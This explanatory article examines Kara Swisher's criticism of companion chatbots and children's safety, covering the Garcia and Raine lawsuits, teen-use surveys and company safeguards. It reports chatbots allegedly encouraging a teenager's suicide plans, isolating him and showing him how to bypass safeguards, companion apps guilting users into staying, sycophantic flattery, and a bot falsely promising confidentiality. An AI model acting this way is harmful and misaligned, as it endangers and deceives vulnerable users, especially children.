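# Kara Swisher on AI chatbots, companions and children's safety

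## Swisher's work and her views on children online before AI companions

Kara Swisher is an American technology journalist, podcast host and author who has covered Silicon Valley since the 1990s. Since 2024 she has argued that AI companies are repeating with children what social media companies did. Her main concern is the companion chatbot, an AI program that acts as a friend, partner or confidant, often in the role of an invented character. On her podcasts she has interviewed parents who sued Character.AI, which offers such characters, or OpenAI, which makes the general assistant ChatGPT, after their sons' suicides. Much of her argument draws on her earlier conclusions about social media.

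### Her podcasts and her influence

Swisher reported for *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, founded the All Things Digital conference and the news site Recode, and later wrote columns for *The New York Times*. Her main outlets now are two podcasts. *On with Kara Swisher* features long interviews. On *Pivot*, which began in 2018, she discusses technology, business and politics with Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University. Vox Media lists new episodes of *Pivot* every Tuesday and Friday.

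Sloan's *‘Podcasts are the NBA’*, an Associated Press profile that Fortune carried in June 2026, measures Swisher's standing mostly by her guests. Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Rahm Emanuel, all possible Democratic candidates for president, appeared on her shows during Donald Trump's second term. Her audience is smaller than those of Megyn Kelly, Tucker Carlson or *Pod Save America*, and Joe Rogan's is far larger than any of these. Podcasting is still a good business for her. Galloway, who runs *Pivot* with her as something close to a joint venture with Vox Media, expected it to be worth $15 million to $20 million in 2026, with a staff of five. In October 2026 the pair also announced a newsletter (Fischer, 2026, *Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway to launch Pivot Post newsletter*).

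### Reporter and advocate

Swisher calls her work "reported analysis" and has adopted the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour's motto, "Be truthful, not neutral". She also asks governments to act, which most beat reporters avoid. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism think tank, told Sloan that shows like Swisher's can come very close to "podcasts that I would not consider journalism". McBride's test is whether the people behind a show set it up to produce fact-based information. Swisher's interviews with named parents and officials meet that test better than her asides on *Pivot*, where she can make a confident generalisation without citing a source.

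The most specific complaint about her independence concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. Swisher, who had known him since his first company, Loopt, posted many scoops about the firing and return on X and Threads. Four months later Altman interviewed her on a San Francisco stage during her book tour. In the transcript, City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), she describes the firing as "just a power struggle" on a board that had become too small and lost its balance. She tells Altman that he does a pretty good job of staying grounded in the dangers of AI, and hopes that OpenAI will be the Google of this century and not its Netscape. She also needles him about copyright payments and a rumoured $7 trillion fundraising. She says she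 started posting because people who should have known better were spreading rumours about his private life, which she had checked and found false.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought Swisher had misjudged the whole episode. In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, he quotes her line "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery" and recalls that she blocked him on X for siding with the directors. The technology blog Disconnect contrasted Swisher's account with that of Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman. According to Toner, two executives had told the board about lying and manipulation by Altman, and he had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said the directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Toner was a party to the dispute, but if even half of her account is right,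 calling it "just a power struggle" was too kind to Altman.

The matter came up again in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff that, in the magazine's words, amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Eight days later the journalist Eric Newcomer released a podcast interview in which he asked Swisher about her closeness to Altman. The episode page, Newcomer's *Kara Swisher* (2026), lists chapters headed "Was Kara Too Close to Sam Altman?", "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation." and, towards the end, "The OpenAI Board Got Out of Whack". The headings are the programme's wording, not quotations from Swisher, but they suggest that her opinion of Altman had dropped while her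 opinion of the board had hardly changed.

OpenAI is one of the companies Swisher accuses of harming children, so a soft spot for Altman would have pulled her towards leniency, but the same interview has a chapter headed "AI Chatbots Are Hurting Kids". The effect of her commercial ties is less clear. *Pivot* has reportedly carried advertising from AI companies, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic in December 2025. Such income could make a host more lenient towards the industry, or make it easier to attack one firm in it.

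### Social media and children before the chatbot lawsuits

Swisher's criticism of social media companies hardened over time. In a pandemic-era interview with the University of Chicago, she called the platforms careless but would not call them malevolent. She said they thought they were protecting people's speech, but the way they ran their sites was hurting people. By 2024 her main explanation was money. Her memoir that year, *Burn Book: A Tech Love Story*, opens with the line "So it was capitalism after all". She complained that founders had promised to change the world, and had believed it themselves, but were never held accountable for the results. She did not object to companies making money. She told Altman's audience that if the book had a theme, it was lack of accountability and forethought. She borrowed an image from the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote that whoever invents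 the ship also invents the shipwreck. She said technology had produced too many shipwrecks, and asked where the lighthouse was.

Swisher was most direct about harm to children in a 2024 CNN interview with Zachary B. Wolf, *Kara Swisher witnessed the tech revolution*. She said, without citing a study, that legions of young girls had lost self-esteem "directly due to social media". She compared this with the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door panel in January 2024. After that accident, she said, planes stopped flying, investigators moved in and people lost their jobs, whereas in technology there was a lot of loud anger but no one faced consequences. The comparison works as a complaint about accountability but is weaker as an argument about cause, because investigators can trace a missing door panel to a particular fault on a particular plane, while a fall in self-esteem across a generation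 has many possible causes.

In the same interview, Swisher discussed the Senate hearing of January 2024, at which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other social media chiefs testified while parents in the room held up pictures of their children. She thought the hearing "long past time" and found the parents "incredibly moving". Wolf then asked how social media should be regulated, and Swisher named privacy law, transparency about algorithms, updated antitrust law and prompt notice of hacks and data breaches. None of these measures is specific to children, and she did not mention an age limit or the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the bill then before Congress on platforms' duties towards minors.

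She did favour one measure for children, which was locking up their phones at school. She told Wolf that a phone is like "a slot machine in your pocket", designed to be hard to put down, so the break from it has to be forced. Her own children's school locked phones in pouches until the end of the day, and she approved. She did not object to screens in general. At the San Francisco event she spoke fondly of her son, then about 20, who loved the documentary series *Frontline* and watched it in pieces on YouTube and Reddit, and she called it a lie that kids only want to watch stupid things. She has since changed her mind about phones for children and young teenagers, according to the description of *AI Is Not Your Therapist with Kara Swisher*, a Clinton Foundation podcast conversation with Chelsea Clinton.

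Swisher was already warning about AI in 2024, but she applied her general argument to companion chatbots later. She told the Associated Press, in an interview that KQED carried, that the lesson she hoped readers would take from *Burn Book* was "Don't get fooled a second time." She wanted governments to make technology executives accountable before AI spread the way social media had. The dangers she described in 2024 were mostly unrelated to companion chatbots. With Altman, she discussed what an autocrat could do with AI, white-collar jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In October 2024, shortly before the first of the chatbot lawsuits, she spoke at the University of Texas. *Live with Kara Swisher* (Airhart, 2024), a summary of the talk, covers concentrated power and technology as both tool and weapon, but does not mention companion chatbots.

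### Section 230 and product liability

When Swisher complained to Wolf that technology companies had "no liability for a lot of what they make", she blamed Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Under the law, courts cannot treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger libels a person on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and it does not cover material that the service helped to create.

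Product liability law lets an injured person sue a maker for harm caused by a defective or inadequately labelled product. The claimant may argue that the particular item was faulty, that the whole design was unreasonably dangerous when a safer one was feasible, or that the maker failed to warn of a risk it should have known about. The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the injury. Courts have disagreed about whether an app is a product at all, but this law appeals to plaintiffs because a complaint about design, such as a feed that never ends, concerns what the company built and not what a user posted, so Section 230 may not bar it. Swisher's remark about liability is now dated. In spring 2026 two juries held social media companies liable for harming young users, according to a listing for the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, *A.I. Backlash Turns Violent + Kara Swisher on Healthmaxxing*.

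### What companion chatbots are and how many teenagers use them

A social media feed shows posts, mostly by other people, and puts first the ones that software predicts will hold a given user's attention. A companion chatbot generates its own replies using a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. The model receives a description of its character, the conversation so far and the user's latest message, and it generates a reply in character. Many services also store details about the user and supply them to the model in later conversations. Because no other user wrote the reply, it is harder for a company to invoke Section 230.

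Michael Robb, who co-wrote a 2025 survey of teenagers' use of companions, cites Nomi, an app that lets users create several companions with their own backstories and personalities. Its terms require users to be at least 18, but there is no effective enforcement, and its long-term memory creates what he calls an illusion of a deepening relationship. Meta has built AI characters into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so a teenager can find a companion in the same app as their feed.

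The newest figures on use come from a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for online safety. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives the results:

| Group | Have used an AI chatbot or companion |
|---|---|
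| Age 9 | 36% |
| Age 11 | 55% |
| Age 13 | 73% |
| All teenagers surveyed | 77% |

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly in their free time. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", and only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

This survey counts homework help and companionship together. The best-known figure for companions alone is 72%, the share of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had used one at least once by spring 2025; 52% used them at least a few times a month. Based on these figures, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called companion use "mainstream teen behavior". But the definition given to respondents was broad. According to the full report, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*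 (2025), it included general tools such as ChatGPT or Claude if respondents used them as companions. Only 33% of the teenagers said they used companions for social interaction and relationships.

Teenagers report much less use when asked about particular purposes. The Pew Research Center surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in September and October 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. According to Courthouse News, the sample was 1,458 teenagers, 64% of whom used chatbots for some purpose. In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 a similar question for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of everyone surveyed. Among AI users who felt lonely often or sometimes, the figure was 45%, compared with 31% of the rest.

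An even higher figure comes from the JED Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, which found that nearly two-thirds of some 5,500 students used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). But the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so they may not resemble American students in general. Without that sample, somewhere between one in eight and one in three American teenagers has turned to a chatbot for company or emotional support, which is well below 72% but still millions of people.

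## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, and what Swisher said about them

Swisher began covering companion chatbots in late October 2024, after Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Ten months later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Swisher interviewed both families. Garcia settled her case in 2026, and the Raines' case is ongoing.

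### Garcia v. Character Technologies

According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and grew attached to several of its characters, especially one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. The complaint alleges that the chats became sexual, that he withdrew from school and friends, and that the character continued the relationship after he mentioned suicide. He died in February 2024.

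Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law. She included Google because the founders had developed similar technology there before leaving, and because Google rehired them in August 2024 and licensed Character.AI's models.

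Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It cited older decisions in which courts had refused to hold the makers of songs, films and games liable for suicides, and it argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, including claims against Google. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so the company could raise the point again later. She treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Press accounts often overstated this as a ruling that a chatbot is a product and not speech.

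### Why the plaintiffs call a chatbot a defective product

That distinction matters to almost every later suit. If a family sues over what a chatbot wrote, the company can answer that words are protected speech, but a suit over how the company built the chatbot looks more like one over a car with bad brakes. Section 230 is already a weaker defence for replies that the company's own model generated.

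In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs suing OpenAI submitted a memorandum containing the fullest list of alleged defects. It is attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The lawyers object to a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy, prompts that keep a conversation going, and round-the-clock availability that can displace other people. They also object to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that harms them. They say OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn people about it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the approach as applying traditional product liability to a new technology.

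A missing age check or parental alert is plainly a matter of design. Features like sycophancy are harder to classify because they reach the user only as words. To prove sycophancy, a lawyer has to quote what the chatbot wrote, and the company can then say that the real complaint is about content. Conway did not have to decide in Garcia's case whether sycophancy is a matter of design or content.

### What Swisher said about the Garcia case

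Within days of the filing, Swisher called Character.AI careless on *Pivot* and said it should be "sued out of existence". She compared its makers to drug dealers and hoped the suit would make an example of them. Galloway called for jail and an age limit, while Swisher's remedy in that exchange was the lawsuit. This fits her older complaint that technology companies are never liable for what they make.

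Swisher was reacting to a complaint, which gives one side's untested account. If the allegations are true, it is fair to infer that the makers were careless. Comparing them to drug dealers also assumes they knew the product was harmful and habit-forming when they sold it, and a plaintiff would normally need internal documents to prove that.

Swisher returned to the case on 5 December 2024 in a 73-minute interview with Garcia and one of Garcia's lawyers, Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal organisation that sues technology companies. The description of On with Kara Swisher's *Did a Chatbot Cause Her Son's Death?* (2024) presents the episode as a discussion of Garcia's allegations. Its wording, such as "alleged wrongdoing", is much more careful than Swisher's remarks on *Pivot*. It also includes both companies' full replies.

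Character.AI told the show that it did not comment on pending litigation, and offered its condolences. It said it had spent the previous seven months adding safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they mention self-harm. By that account, this work began after Sewell's death. The timing would have been of limited use to a plaintiff in court, however damning it looks, because federal rules of evidence generally bar using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make repairs.

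Google replied that the two companies were "completely separate, unrelated" and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The second claim may well be right, but "unrelated" is hard to reconcile with the licensing deal and the return of both founders to Google four months earlier.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

By November 2025, Garcia's lawyers and their partners at the Seattle-based Social Media Victims Law Center had taken on five more families with cases against Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and did not publish the terms. A settlement compensates a family and spares it a trial, but it doesn't establish fault. This one also ended the most advanced test of the product theory before a jury could hear it, and made less of an example of the company than Swisher had hoped.

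Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts and sell its assets under a court's supervision. Character.AI's assets included its users' conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the first bid for the assets was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

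Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company had argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data, but its chatbots had given users a different impression. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on sales of personal data. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court had ordered one by the end of November.

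The company announced the result of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts with a bid worth more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A Disney affiliate won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Character.AI says the buyer will keep the app running and will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. However, the data may still include children who signed up with an adult's date of birth. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

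The company Swisher wanted sued out of existence is bankrupt, but its app is due to continue under a new owner. The company had settled with the families nine months before it filed for bankruptcy, so the timing does not show that the lawsuits were the cause.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and over the following months told it more and more about his distress. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him to plan. They also allege that it systematically isolated him from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

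According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, a figure Matthew Raine repeated to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The legal claims are defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. The family's lawyers also said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the product to market for the sake of its valuation (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In October 2025 the Raines amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for conversations about suicide.

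Swisher interviewed Matthew and Maria Raine and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, on 25 September 2025, nine days after the Senate hearing and two months before OpenAI set out its defence in court. As with Garcia and Jain, her guests were the plaintiffs and their lawyer. The parents can describe their son and what they found on his phone better than anyone else. But they and Edelson are arguing one side of the dispute over whether OpenAI is legally responsible, and on that question the episode should carry about as much weight as a well-told opening statement.

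In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). It also blamed misuse, because its terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards, which OpenAI says Adam tried to do. The complaint alleges that the chatbot itself showed him how to bypass the safeguards. Edelson replied that the company was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to an NBC News story reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT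 is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

OpenAI also pleaded Section 230. The California litigation may eventually settle whether that defence works for a chatbot's own replies, though not soon. On 3 February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management before trial. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also halted challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was still deciding who would lead for the plaintiffs, and he warned their lawyers against "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

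### Later suits against OpenAI

The number of cases has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that in July 2026 there were about two dozen cases in California against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last for years.

Many of these cases concern adults. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven together in November 2025, six about adults and one about a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. One of the lawyers told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had designed its GPT-4o model to entangle users emotionally "regardless of age, gender, or background". If that is right, the alleged defect endangers adults as well as the children Swisher stresses, and keeping minors away from chatbots would address only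 part of it. Lawyers are still filing cases about children too. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), as Jain's organisation now calls itself, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

In the same week, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies deception as the states' main charge. They allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not, and gave its app unjustified age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim has a practical advantage over a wrongful death claim because the state generally has to prove that the company made false or misleading statements, but not that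 a chatbot caused any particular death.

### What the chat logs can prove

The families have to prove their case, and their best evidence is the chats. After most suicides, nobody can reconstruct what the person read and heard in the last weeks, but a chat log preserves part of it word for word, with the time of every message. The log can show whether the chatbot encouraged a plan or argued against it, how often it offered a helpline and what it wrote next, and how the conversations changed over the months. Together with the company's internal records, the log can also show what the company's systems had detected, which bears on whether the harm was foreseeable.

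Chat logs cannot show what would have happened to Sewell without the chatbot. He might have found the same encouragement elsewhere, told a friend, or told nobody. The logs also omit most of his life offline. According to his mother's own complaint, he had seen a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His mother attributes his decline to Character.AI. A defence lawyer would have suggested that the illness came first and led to the heavy use, and the chats alone could not have settled who was right.

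In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause, and a jury can divide the blame among several parties. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are not a complete defence for OpenAI, because a company can be liable for making a vulnerable person worse, but they do make it harder to show how much difference ChatGPT made. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not liable, although they recognise exceptions.

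The main figures each side cites are weaker evidence than they seem. The Raines' count of 1,275 mentions of suicide does not separate encouragement from warning, and some of the mentions may have come in messages urging Adam to get help. OpenAI's 100 referrals show that ChatGPT offered help, but also that the danger was visible in the conversation more than 100 times and that the conversation continued. Readers would need the whole record to judge, and it is not public. In November 2025, OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the chats quoted in the complaint needed more context, and it filed the transcripts under seal.

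In its answer, OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company bases this on messages in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. This may persuade a jury to spread the blame. But by OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT had received the same signs of distress, and Adam had told it that nobody else was acting on them. That is good evidence of the kind of carelessness Swisher alleged against Character.AI, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

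## Her argument that AI companies are repeating social media's failures

Swisher thinks the carelessness alleged in these lawsuits is how the technology industry normally treats children. She has never set the argument out formally, but her remarks are consistent. She says companies release products to children before finding out how the products affect them, make money by holding attention, and add protections only after deaths, lawsuits or bad press. She also believes chatbots will harm children as social media did, but there is much less evidence for that than for her claims about how companies behave.

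### Releasing products before testing them for children

At a San Francisco festival run by the broadcaster KQED in May 2025, Swisher said technology companies refuse responsibility for anything they do, including hurting children, according to a transcript on Singju Post. She cited Sewell Setzer's death and a *Wall Street Journal* story about sexualised Meta chatbots that children could use. The companies "just put it out there", she said, and after an accident "they act like victims themselves".

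Three months later Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. This was worse than failing to test, because someone at Meta had considered the case and written that it was acceptable.

OpenAI's record fits her complaint in a different way, because the company tested its product but not specifically for flattery, the fault that matters most to someone confiding in a chatbot. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered users too heavily. OpenAI explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward replies that agree with them. It admitted that none of its pre-release tests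 specifically measured sycophancy, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Making money from attention

When Swisher talks about attention, she usually means social media. In Pivot's *Meta and YouTube Lose in Court* (2026), she says the companies wanted to attract tweens because they would become lifelong customers, and compares this to Joe Camel, the cartoon cigarette mascot.

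The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because the companies make money differently. A social media company sells advertising, so it earns more when people spend longer on the feed. A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every reply, so its heaviest users may cost more than they bring in. But it still needs subscribers to renew. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it said it would not show them to users under 18.

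Better evidence comes from how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a paper by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot pressured the user to stay, for example by using guilt or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments with adults, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, built for mental wellness, never used the tactics, so a companion chatbot can work without them.

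### What Swisher thinks is new about chatbots

Swisher distinguishes chatbots from social media feeds. On *Pivot* in late October 2024, she argued that a bot offers a lonely child an easy substitute for human relationships, which are difficult. Children learn from friends who get bored, disagree or have other plans, whereas a companion chatbot is always available and requires very little of the child.

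Shae Gardner made the same point about the worst cases on a podcast from the think tank Brookings. She said the most visible harms involved people who experienced a chatbot as a "one-to-one complete substitute" for support from a real therapist, friend or partner.

Swisher returned to the subject in 2026 in a conversation with Chelsea Clinton titled *AI Is Not Your Therapist*. The Clinton Foundation lists chatbots' sycophancy among the conversation's topics. Sycophancy is a particular problem in therapy because a therapist sometimes has to tell a patient that a belief is false or a plan is bad, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may agree. Craig (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist*, describes the warm, affirming tone in which chatbots answer private questions, and reports that clinicians at Columbia University are studying whether that tone reinforces harmful beliefs in vulnerable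 users.

This opinion is hard to reconcile with another of hers. Fore (2026), in *It tastes like a Twinkie*, quotes her saying of AI that "Human beings don't like it", and that people are moving towards the genuine and "craving community". If that is true of children too, few of them should settle for an artificial friend. Both opinions could still be right, since people often consume artificial things even when they prefer real ones, and a child with no friends has no better alternative to a chatbot. But in that case the danger is concentrated among lonely children, whereas her language often implies that it is general.

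### Adding protections after lawsuits

The dates mostly support Swisher here.

| Date | What the company did | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls | Two Texas families sued |
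| September 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | The Raines sued |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | More families sued, and senators proposed banning AI companions for minors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued, and about two dozen cases were pending in California |

When a company is sued often, any change it makes will seem like a reaction to a lawsuit, so the order of events does not prove the motive. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said for the first time that it would add parental controls, and Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban. "Only" is too strong, though, because ChatGPT was already directing people to helplines before Adam Raine died, and Character.AI already had filters for sexual content.

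Character.AI's ban was the most drastic of these changes. The company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended such chat for them by 25 November 2025. They could still use the app to make videos and stories. Character.AI said regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. Swisher similarly argues that the relationship may be harmful even if no single message is. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

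OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and gave parents more control. From September 2025, parents could link their account to their child's and change the child's settings. OpenAI called the controls a "good starting point", according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, got round them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

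ChatGPT for Teens, which followed on 18 August 2026, partly addresses that weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version reminds users to take breaks and is supposed to make clear that it is an AI without feelings, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). OpenAI also promised to notify parents about dangerous chats.

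Common Sense Media's researchers tested these promises with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), they rate ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and ask OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but no parent received an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Some protections had worsened since the launch.

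The test also found that the teen version had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but it used other language that invited users to stay, even when they seemed to be in crisis. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work.

OpenAI may have a point about the alerts, because the accounts were new, the teenagers were invented, and a system that looks for a pattern over weeks might treat a real user differently. Still, if the system alerted parents in even a quarter of such cases, the chance of no alerts from a dozen accounts would be only about 3%. A parent who has just linked an account will also expect the alerts to work from the first day. For this reason, Common Sense Media worries about false confidence. Abby McCloskey, a Bloomberg columnist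 who shares much of Swisher's view, has the same worry, and warns in *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids* (2026) that a version marketed to teenagers may make parents and teachers more comfortable with it, and so increase use.

Swisher had already reached a similar conclusion about Instagram. In Pivot's *OpenAI Backtracks, Elon's Netflix Boycott, and Instagram Safety Features* (2025), she discusses a report by a former Meta employee and several nonprofits that tested 47 of Meta's 53 safety features for teenagers and found most of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. "Even when they're trying, it's hard to do," Swisher said. This explanation is more generous than her usual one, that companies do not care, but it leads to the harsher conclusion that a company that tries and fails to make a product safe for children should not offer it to them.

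OpenAI and Character.AI can say in their defence that they introduced parental tools faster than Instagram and Snapchat did, though not faster than TikTok. Instagram launched in October 2010 and gave parents supervision tools in March 2022, more than eleven years later, and Snapchat took almost as long. OpenAI took less than three years with ChatGPT, and Character.AI took about two and a half to offer parents a weekly summary of their child's activity. TikTok let parents link their accounts to their children's in 2020, less than two years after it absorbed the app Musical.ly and took over its young American audience. AI companies also had social media's mistakes to learn from. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a three-year delay exposes many more children when a product spreads that quickly.

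### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Swisher's comparison gained force on 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury blamed them for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. The case concerned features such as endless scrolling and automatic recommendations. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial. A day earlier, according to Good Morning America, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation.

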